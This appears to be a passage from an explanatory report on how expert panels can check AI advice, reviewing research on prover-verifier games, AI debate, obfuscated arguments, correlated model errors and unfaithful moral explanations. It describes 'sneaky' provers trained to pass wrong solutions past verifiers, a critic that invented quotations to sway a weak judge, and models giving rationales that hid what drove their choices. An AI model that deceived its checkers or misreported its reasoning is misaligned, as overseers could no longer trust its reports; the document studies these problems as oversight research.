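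The figures matter more to a member who considers preventing one death worth 5 cases of overtreatment. For this member, the benefit of screening is worth 10 cases if it prevents 2 deaths and 15 if it prevents 3, and only the second exceeds the harm of 12 cases. This member should check the figures carefully, and the causal judgement too, because a trial's figures may no longer apply.

An AI could support its figures with a dozen accurate citations but explain the weighting in only one sentence. The panel would then have excellent evidence for the figures, which most of its members might never have disputed, but little for the weighting.

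### Training models to be checkable

Developers can train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with two models from the GPT-4 family and school arithmetic problems. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power learned to predict which were right. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was "helpful", and for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was "sneaky". Each round's solutions, including the deceptive ones, became training data for the next verifier.

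Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover only to get the right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions from when the prover was less heavily trained, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The helpful prover's solutions stayed as easy to judge as before training, but its accuracy improved only half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only to get the right answers.

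The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds and people caught fewer of them, but this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its answers were right, and found no significant improvement in people's judgements of its solutions. The method also needs known answers so that the verifier can learn which convincing solutions are wrong, and nobody has those for screening policy.

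Kim and Lee avoided the loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a checkable form while keeping the answer. Accuracy was 56.9% with the translator and 57.0% without it, while a single model trained roughly as Kirchner and colleagues had done reached 22.3%. Both models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

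The translator writes its explanation after the first model has found the answer, so the explanation may not describe how the first model found it. This matters only for steps that the reader can't check.

The reasoning of more recent models is not always easy for weaker ones to follow. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning trace and measured how often they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to have less helpful traces, though the link was fairly weak. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models whose traces they used but ranked eleventh for how much its traces helped, while Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the four most accurate, ranked first.

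Roytburg and colleagues also found that this measure helped predict how well weak models could check traces in mathematics and logic, but it was less useful for predicting this when traces depended on facts. Writing out every step helps a checker who can test the steps, but she can't learn from the steps whether a factual premise is true.

### How much a passed check is worth

An explanation is stronger evidence the more checks it allows and passes, and a check counts for more if a wrong explanation would probably fail it. Suppose correct explanations always pass an arithmetic check and wrong ones pass 98% of the time, because modern AI systems rarely make arithmetic mistakes. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then only 1.02. Passing ten independent checks of this kind would raise the specialist's belief that the AI is right from 20% to only 23%. Passing a single check that correct explanations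 pass 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time would raise it from 20% to 50%.

The explanation must also include claims specific enough to check. "Overtreatment is a serious concern" is so vague that it would pass almost any check, so passing one adds little credibility. "This trial found 12 overtreated people per 1,000 after fifteen years" could be wrong in several ways. But that detail should add little credibility unless someone looks up the trial, because invented details can be just as specific as real ones.

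This rule works best where experts can check every step through to the conclusion, as they can in mathematics. In fields that depend on judgement, often nobody can check the step that decides the matter. An AI that recommends a naval blockade may be right about the number of ships, the distances and the fuel they need, and a naval staff could confirm all of this within a day. But whether to order the blockade may depend on whether the other side would back down, which the staff can't check.

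## Hearing the case for and against

When an expert can't check the decisive step of an AI's argument herself, she can have someone with the opposite aim attack it. If the AI argues against a screening programme by citing one trial and leaving out four that found something different, an opponent who wants to keep the programme has good reason to bring up the other four. In Yudkowsky's coin example, where one speaker reports only the heads, a second who reported only the tails would complete the record. A simple way to present both sides is a text that lists the points for each, like the one Palod and colleagues tested. Researchers have put more work into having two AI systems answer each other.

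### A game that honesty should win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who may know far less than either system, picks the one that gave the most true and useful information, and the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and systems trained to win debates should learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues stressed that only experiments could show whether the claim holds.

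In one example, two debaters can see a photograph that the judge can't. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge, and can't fake it. Alice says truthfully that the photograph shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't agree, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals, and the judge can decide that she has won without seeing the rest of the photograph.

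Irving and colleagues tried a version of this with handwritten digits and a computer program as the judge. Given six random pixels, the program named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. Part of that gain came from the program choosing between two digits instead of ten. The liar also had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its answer and the program again chose among all ten digits, the honest player won 74.4% of the time. A panel could similarly have each side write down its position before the argument starts.

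A short debate can also settle a very long argument. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion. If she is wrong, her count must be wrong for either the lower or the upper half of the range, and Bob says which. After about 30 halvings, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In the same way, an opponent could trace a disputed total in the AI's cost model to one wrong price for the cancer panel to check.

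### Judges who have not read the text

The first experiments with people were discouraging. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found that arguments and counter-arguments for two possible answers didn't make judges more accurate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results with longer debates between people, most of them from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to an adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter than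 the conversations with advisers.

In 52% of the sessions with an adviser where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an opponent could have quoted that evidence. Judges of debates made other mistakes, such as deciding after one round, before either side could answer the other's claims. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage (judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of sessions with an adviser), partly because GPT-4 seldom quoted anything new and argued badly for wrong answers.

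In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question and found a clear benefit. People were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after talking to a single AI adviser and 60% with neither. The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by picking the most convincing of several drafts, and used another AI as the judge. More persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate, much as the best-of-20 calculation would predict, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. So selecting drafts for persuasiveness may do little harm, and may even help, when both sides do it.

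Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on the verified quotes. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, with AI models as the judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every type of task. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it gave little or no benefit on the other tasks. Much of debate's advantage in the reading experiments may therefore have come from revealing hidden evidence rather than from improving the judges' reasoning. A specialist who already knows the main screening trials would gain less from a debate than someone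 who has never read them.

Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI defends the answer it would have chosen itself. This is closer to ordinary use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. The AI judges were about equally convinced by a single adviser whether its choice was right or wrong. When the adviser faced an opponent, the judges rejected its wrong choices much more often and its right choices somewhat more often.

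### Contested claims

Unlike these judges, a cancer panel has strong opinions before it hears any argument. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with firm views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to judge factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o, given relevant sources, played the debaters in some sessions and a single adviser in others. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debates, up from 63.2% beforehand. After sessions with an adviser, the figure was 60.0%, slightly lower than before those sessions.

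The people with mainstream views are the closest match to the panel, because they started from the scientific consensus. When a single adviser argued against their first answer, they switched 78% of the time if the adviser was right and 61% of the time if it was wrong, so their changes of mind were almost no evidence that it was right (a likelihood ratio of about 1.3). The published figures imply that after a debate they abandoned 43% of their wrong answers but only 13% of their right ones, a ratio of about 3.2. If the specialist were like them, being persuaded by a single AI should raise her belief in its advice from 20% to 24%, and being persuaded after a debate should raise it to about 45%.

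Debate has a drawback here too, because it corrected far fewer of these people's mistakes than an adviser who happened to be right. If the panel is wrong about screening, a debate is less likely than a correct adviser to change the panel's mind. The adviser figures come from only 116 sessions, and among people with sceptical views, debate's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 507 people and a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5. The claims were about developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The table compares the four experiments that used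 human judges. Where it gives two starting figures, the first is for the adviser group and the second is for the debate group.

| Experiment | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4%, 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3%, 41.3% | 48.8% | 57.6% |

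Debate was 9 to 10 points ahead in all four. That consistency is encouraging, but the adviser was designed to be wrong about half the time, and an AI that is usually right would be harder to beat. Debate's benefit over no help varied much more, and was largest where debaters could quote a text the judge hadn't read. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right only slightly more often than chance.

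Carro and colleagues also tried several ways to combine judges' opinions. Weighting votes by each person's confidence did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the debate, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Panel members might therefore do well to read both sides and record their verdicts before they talk to each other.

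Rhetoric can still work when the speaker has an opponent. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches with jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or heavy emphasis on an early point. Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may contain weaker tricks. Still, the shift is nearly as large as debate's whole advantage over a single adviser.

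None of the judges in these experiments were specialists in the subject under debate. A cancer specialist should be better at noticing which side has misdescribed a trial, but she also starts with a stronger opinion.

### Flaws that neither side can find

The debate about prime numbers works because Bob always knows which half of the range contains the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that this often failed when people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a wrong answer, and both sides would know the argument was flawed but neither could say where. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

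*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscated arguments with the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that this number has factors, but finding them could take far longer than any debate. Alice claims that it has none. She divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses a range, Alice divides it again.

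Suppose the AI's cost model for the screening programme has 200 steps and one is wrong. An opponent may be confident that the total is too high, because other countries pay far less, but not know which step is wrong. If the panel checks ten steps at random, it has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. A correct model with 200 steps would look much the same to the panel, because an opponent can always insist that it has a mistake somewhere.

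Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a different game, *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim is.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

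Alice is rewarded for spotting an error in Bob's probabilities only if she correctly says whether the probability is too high or too low. Suppose one of her ten smaller claims is false and neither of them knows which. Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't do better than guess, so she gains very little by challenging any of his figures, and his doubts count against her conclusion.

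Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, match a dishonest Alice without needing vastly more computing power than she has. They also prove that an honest Alice can win, assuming that she can answer every smaller claim correctly and that her argument is *stable*. In a stable argument, small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

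Their example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two-thirds of them did. Overturning that majority would mean discrediting a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 200 steps that must all hold, a single error overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 200 and a 0.5% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn it. The game rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because nothing in it distinguishes them from obfuscated ones.

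The method is also limited in practice because Bob's work grows steeply with the number of smaller claims in each round. With ten claims, one factor in the formula for his effort is about a billion. An earlier version of the main theorem also defined stability incorrectly, and three members of the team found and corrected the error. The results describe systems that have already learned to play the game well, and the last step assumes that a person can judge a simple claim correctly.

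The idea of stability is useful to the panel even without the game. An AI's argument is more stable if it bases its overtreatment figure on six independent trials than if it chains together six assumptions about a single trial. But the advice to end the programme also depends on how the AI weighs overtreatment against deaths, and extra trials can't make that part of the argument more stable.

### Disputes about judgement

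Debate therefore has the most support where one side can quote or calculate something decisive. If the AI took its figure for overtreatment from a five-year follow-up, an opponent can quote the fifteen-year result and the panel can look it up. But neither side can quote anything that settles how many overtreated patients are worth one life. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) draws a similar contrast. It is easy to see who has won a debate about the solution to some equations, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. It is harder to check which of two immigration policies benefits society more.

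Experiments on questions about values can't count right answers, so they measure persuasiveness instead. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. The result of a debate about values may therefore reflect the model's leaning rather than which side has the better case. However, arguments against the model's own leaning got higher ratings for clarity and relevance. When the sides spoke in turn, the second speaker had a significant advantage, so a panel should run such a debate in both orders.

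A debate can still help with a question of judgement by settling the factual disputes around it, so that the panel can spend its time deciding how to weigh the considerations. An opponent's skill at refuting lies will not help much with that decision.

### Assumptions that both sides share

In most of these experiments, the same model argued both sides, and two copies of a model probably share the same false beliefs. If both assume that cancer treatment has barely improved since the 1980s trials, neither has a reason to raise the subject, and the panel could read a lively debate that never mentions the AI's most important mistake.

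Switching to another developer's model gives limited help because different models often make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical up to scale. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would reduce the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

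The overlap may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models do too, and that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. Using models from different families offers some protection. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used probes on models' activations to detect whether the models treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26.

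These studies measured what models conclude when nobody tells them which side to take. An AI told to attack a case may challenge something it would otherwise accept, just as the models in Costello and colleagues' experiments argued for conspiracy theories they could recognise as false. The panel could therefore tell the opposing model to list the premises both sides have accepted and attack each one. None of the debate experiments described here tested whether that exposes a shared mistake.

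### Cheaper ways to hear the other side

The easiest option is to ask the same model for the best objections to its own answer. This may turn up a trial that the first answer left out, but the model's false assumptions will still affect its objections. The panel should ask in a new conversation and paste in the argument without saying where it came from.

A single critique from a separate AI may give a judge most of the benefit of a full debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming and logic problems with AI judges. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic lowered the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points and changed little how often it rejected right ones. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

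In the other two pairings the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking the answer once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings, but it suggests that the panel should treat an AI's objection as a claim to verify. Critics can also mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained debaters on mathematics, a critic facing a deliberately weakened judge routinely invented quotations instead of criticising the mathematics, and these easily swayed the judge. Extra rounds of debate helped more with this weaker judge, so a panel that can't check an objection should at least let the other side answer it.

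The panel's own experts could also write the reply. Their mistakes are less likely to match the AI's, and a specialist may know that a trial used outdated equipment even if that isn't prominent in any paper. But the AI systems that beat champion debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did so largely by making more claims, so a long AI case could beat a short human reply even if the AI was wrong. A panel could set the same length limits for both sides, as Michael and colleagues did for their debaters.

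The expert doesn't need to answer every claim. Irving and colleagues propose that refuting one of the opponent's points should be enough to win. This rule suits a chain of reasoning in which every step matters. It works less well for a collection of weak evidence, because refuting one study doesn't refute the others. For such evidence, they suggest that each side state its confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the other side overstated it. If an AI says its estimate of overtreatment is rough, it should not lose the argument for that reason, but it should lose if its advice depends on the estimate being exact.

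## What an explanation reveals about error and about values

After a debate, the panel and the AI could agree on every figure and still disagree about screening as much as before. The panel would then want to know whether the AI has made a mistake or weighs the outcomes differently.

A person's *weight* is the number of cases of overtreatment they consider as bad as one death. With 2 deaths prevented and 12 people overtreated per 1,000, the AI's advice makes sense only for a weight below 6. If the panel's weight is 10 and the AI's is 4, preventing 2 deaths is worth 20 cases of overtreatment to the panel and only 8 to the AI. In that case, if the figures for deaths and overtreatment are right, the two sides disagree about values.

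Now suppose the AI misread its source and the true figure for overtreatment is 3. Even at a weight of 4, the benefit is worth 8 cases and the harm is 3, so the AI should have advised keeping the programme. Its values still differ from the panel's, but they disagree about the programme only because the AI got a fact wrong.

| People actually overtreated per 1,000 | Right advice at the AI's weight of 4 | Right advice at the panel's weight of 10 | Why the AI says end and the panel says keep |
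|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Keep | Keep | The AI's figure is wrong |
| 9 | End | Keep | Their weights differ, although the AI's figure is also wrong |
| 12 | End | Keep | Their weights differ |
| 25 | End | End | The panel has underestimated overtreatment |

If the true figure is 9, the panel could prove the AI wrong about overtreatment and still get the same advice.

The AI would write the same rationale in all four cases, because it always believes the figure is 12. The panel could find a wrong figure by looking up the trial, but it would also need the AI's weight to know whether correcting the figure would change the advice. It can't work out the weight from the statement "The harm outweighs the benefit", which fits any weight below 6. An AI with a weight of 1, for example, would end the programme even if only 3 people were overtreated.

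MedEthEx, an early system, had explicit weights of a kind. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist trained it by scoring possible responses to a case, such as a patient refusing treatment, on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. The ethicist also chose the right response, and the program looked for a rule that linked the scores to all the choices. A critic could dispute such a rule directly. But MedEthEx couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its rule could only approximate the views of whoever had trained it.

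A language model can state a weight when asked, but that weight may not be the one behind its advice. The panel can estimate the weight behind the advice by varying the number of overtreated people in its question. If the advice changes from keeping the programme to ending it at about 8 people, the weight is about 4. If it changes at 18, the weight is about 9, even if the AI stated a weight of 4.

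### Value premises that look like facts

Few explanations give a weight as a number. More often the weight is hidden in a word that seems purely descriptive.

Suppose the AI writes that screening leads to 12 *unnecessary* treatments per 1,000 people. This could mean that the 12 cancers would never have troubled the patients, which is a factual claim, though hard to verify. It could also mean that doctors should not have treated those cancers. But doctors can't tell beforehand which cancers are harmless, so that judgement depends on how much risk of death is worth accepting to avoid surgery. A specialist who agrees with the factual claim may accept the judgement along with it.

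Calling harms "disproportionate" to benefits always requires a judgment about how much each counts, because they come in different units. If the AI calls 12 cases of overtreatment disproportionate to 2 prevented deaths, it has assumed that preventing one death is worth less than avoiding 6 cases of overtreatment. That assumption is the point in dispute, but in the middle of a paragraph it reads like another finding from the trial.

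*Significant* has a technical meaning as well as an everyday one. Suppose 3 of 1,000 screened people die of the cancer and 5 of 1,000 unscreened people do. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance, so a statistician would correctly report no significant reduction in deaths. A reader might conclude that the reduction is too small to matter, although 2 deaths per 1,000 is the benefit the panel and the AI are arguing about. In a trial with millions of people, even a reduction that hardly anyone cared about could be statistically significant.

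An explanation can also contain a value judgement in what it omits. If the AI adds up deaths and overtreatment but ignores the anxiety that false alarms cause, it gives that anxiety a weight of zero. If it counts deaths rather than years of life lost, it treats a death at 50 and a death at 85 as equally bad.

A useful test is whether two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about the sentence. If they could, the sentence contains a value premise, and the expert can bring it out by asking the AI:

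- Would these treatments have seemed unnecessary to a doctor at the time, or only in hindsight?
- How few overtreated patients would make the harm proportionate?
- How large was the effect, and how uncertain is it?
- Which outcomes did you leave out of the comparison?

The question about proportion gives the weight directly. If the AI answers "fewer than 8" for 2 prevented deaths, its stated weight is 4.

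A thorough list of considerations is no substitute for these answers, because an AI with a weight of 4 and a panel with a weight of 10 could write identical lists. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked AI models to list the points that a good analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, as philosophers had already done. Across 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar reasonably conclude that models know more about ethics than some earlier tests suggested. But four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, so a good list doesn't even distinguish strong models from weak ones.

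### A principle that failed in the next case

Models sometimes explain a moral choice by naming a principle, as GPT-5.2 did in the trolley problem from Mayne and colleagues.

Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a scenario in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. Both models chose to continue. GPT-5.2 explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people, and Claude cited a principle of not taking active measures that cause direct harm. (The paper's main text attributes that principle to GPT-5.2, but the wording in the transcripts is Claude's.) When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, both models chose to swerve.

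The stated principles can't explain both answers, because swapping the genders doesn't change which option is the active one. Both models spared the women both times, which suggests that gender made the difference. Neither explanation gave gender as a reason, and a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong answer to the new question.

This case does not show that the models value women's lives more. Mayne and colleagues recorded only one answer to each question, and a model that chose at random would spare the women both times in a quarter of such pairs. The researchers also picked this example out of 1,000 pairs because it was so misleading. In another dilemma with equal deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that its choice was arbitrary. In the researchers' income-prediction task, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two cases differed in sex or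 race. The researchers think most unfaithful explanations arose because the reasoning was hard to describe, not because the models were trying to hide social bias.

Even a real preference might be tiny, since four people die either way and the slightest leaning is enough to decide the choice. To find out how much gender counts, the researchers would have to compare four women with five men, then with six, and ask each question many times.

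The panel can still use the method. If the AI opposes screening on the principle that doctors should not harm healthy people, the panel can ask it about a vaccine that prevents as many deaths and harms as many healthy people as screening does. If the AI readily recommends the vaccine, it either has another reason for opposing screening or applies the principle inconsistently.

### When there are no stable weights

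Some answers to moral questions may not reflect stable values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave an older model, Llama 2, the same kind of self-driving-car dilemma. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose B or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences about whom to save reversed. An analyst who used only one set of labels would have reported values that came largely from the labels.

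More recent models have a milder version of this problem. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the moral choices of each of five models fitted a ranking. They gave the models pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. If a model judges disloyalty worse than unfairness and unfairness worse than cruelty, it should also judge disloyalty worse than cruelty, or no set of weights on the principles can reproduce its choices.

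Each model judged six sets of stories, each in two versions that differed only in which story of a pair came first. Choices fitted a single ranking in 36 of the 60 tests, but in only 8 did the model follow the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or which choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, it moved the kind of violation that Grok ranked worst to second-least serious. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest model, with consistent results in three of six sets.

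Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its tests, four of the five models appeared to have clear and similar rankings. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from individual tests. A panel that runs its question a hundred times should therefore check how the answers vary with order and wording before averaging them. An average weight of 4 could come from an AI that uses a weight of 1 when the question mentions overtreatment first and 7 when it mentions deaths first.

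Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and determined each choice from the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. Models that reason before answering may be more consistent. But an AI that weighs considerations inconsistently could still write a confident rationale each time, and nobody could tell from one rationale that the next would imply a different weighting.

### Admired moral reasoning

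People often think highly of AI moral reasoning. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral judgements without telling them who had written each one, and GPT-4's judgements got higher ratings than people's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), points out that university undergraduates wrote the human judgements, and attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to stylistic language.

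Later studies compared AI advice with that of a stronger human adviser, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column *The Ethicist*. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, added MBA students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy to the usual lay raters. There was no detectable difference in how useful raters found GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. When forced to choose, raters preferred GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

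These ratings show that models can write moral advice that educated readers respect, but not which values the advice rests on, since a model can write well for opposite values. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Its advice influenced people in either direction, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence.

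In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) had GPT-4o argue both sides of everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an uncle an old laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. People moved towards whichever side the advice took. They rated the unselfish advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39, although the same model had written both on instruction. The gap probably reflects the readers' own values more than any difference in skill, since people tend to think advice is good when they approve of what it recommends. If an oncologist admires the AI's moral reasoning, this may mainly show that its values are close to hers, at least on the points she noticed.

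Landes and colleagues also tested whether the reasons mattered. A recommendation to sell to the higher bidder was just as persuasive when its reasons were replaced with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient, moved people about 7 points the other way on a 100-point scale. Readers seem to have checked for obvious nonsense and otherwise accepted the recommendation. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, arguments lost most of their effect without evidence. People may rely on evidence more when the question is factual. If so, the weight the AI gives to a value is the part of its case that the panel is most likely to accept without examining.

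### Experts' principles shift too

Moral philosophers show this kind of instability too, which bears on whether to hold it against AI. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people pairs of well-known dilemmas. In *Switch*, you can divert a runaway boxcar so that it kills one person instead of five. In *Push*, you can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. People who saw *Push* first were more likely to judge the two actions equally bad, and the order influenced philosophers about as much as it influenced everyone else.

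The order also seemed to affect the philosophers' principles. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect, which would justify treating *Push* as worse than *Switch*. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine if they had seen *Switch* first and 46% if they had seen *Push* first. When the researchers also varied the order of another pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Even among people with a philosophy PhD who specialised or claimed competence in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel interprets these results to mean that some philosophers reached their verdicts for reasons they were unaware of and then chose a principle to fit. A model might similarly write a rationale after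 reaching its answer.

A larger follow-up by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, did not reproduce the effect on principles. Order again changed philosophers' verdicts on the cases, even when they had to pause and reflect. But 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing *Switch* first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference well within chance. So there is good evidence that irrelevant details shift experts' moral verdicts, but mixed evidence that they shift experts' principles.

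In the follow-up, philosophers also chose between a safe and a risky programme for dealing with a disaster such as a disease outbreak. When the question described how many people would die, 79% chose the risky programme, compared with 32% when it described the same outcomes as people saved. The panel's weight of 10 could depend on wording in the same way. Before treating the AI's 4 as the outlier, panel members should work out their own weights from several versions of the question and give the AI the same versions.

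Ethicists' stated principles may be rationalisations, just as the AI's may be, but the two cases are not entirely alike. Wasson and colleagues cite research in which people's moral judgements did fit consistent rankings. A model's quirks also spread further than a person's. If one philosopher responds oddly to the order of a question, colleagues may not, but a hundred health services that put the same question to the same model could all get advice with the same bias.

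### Working out the cause

An expert can infer different things about the cause of a disagreement depending on whether the AI's explanation is sound and whether it is faithful. No trial can show that a weight is true, so "sound" in this table means that the facts are right and, given the weight, the conclusion follows from them.

| Sound? | Faithful? | What the expert can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The AI's advice doesn't come from a mistake in its argument. The expert has missed or misjudged a fact, or uses a different weight. |
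| No | Yes | The flaw helped to produce the advice, so a mistake is the likely cause, unless the AI's weight would lead to the same advice without it. |
| Yes | No | The argument supports the conclusion at that weight, but the cause could be a different weight, a hint in the question or a remembered answer. |
| No | No | The argument doesn't support the conclusion, and its flaw doesn't reveal the cause, which could be a mistake or a difference in values. |

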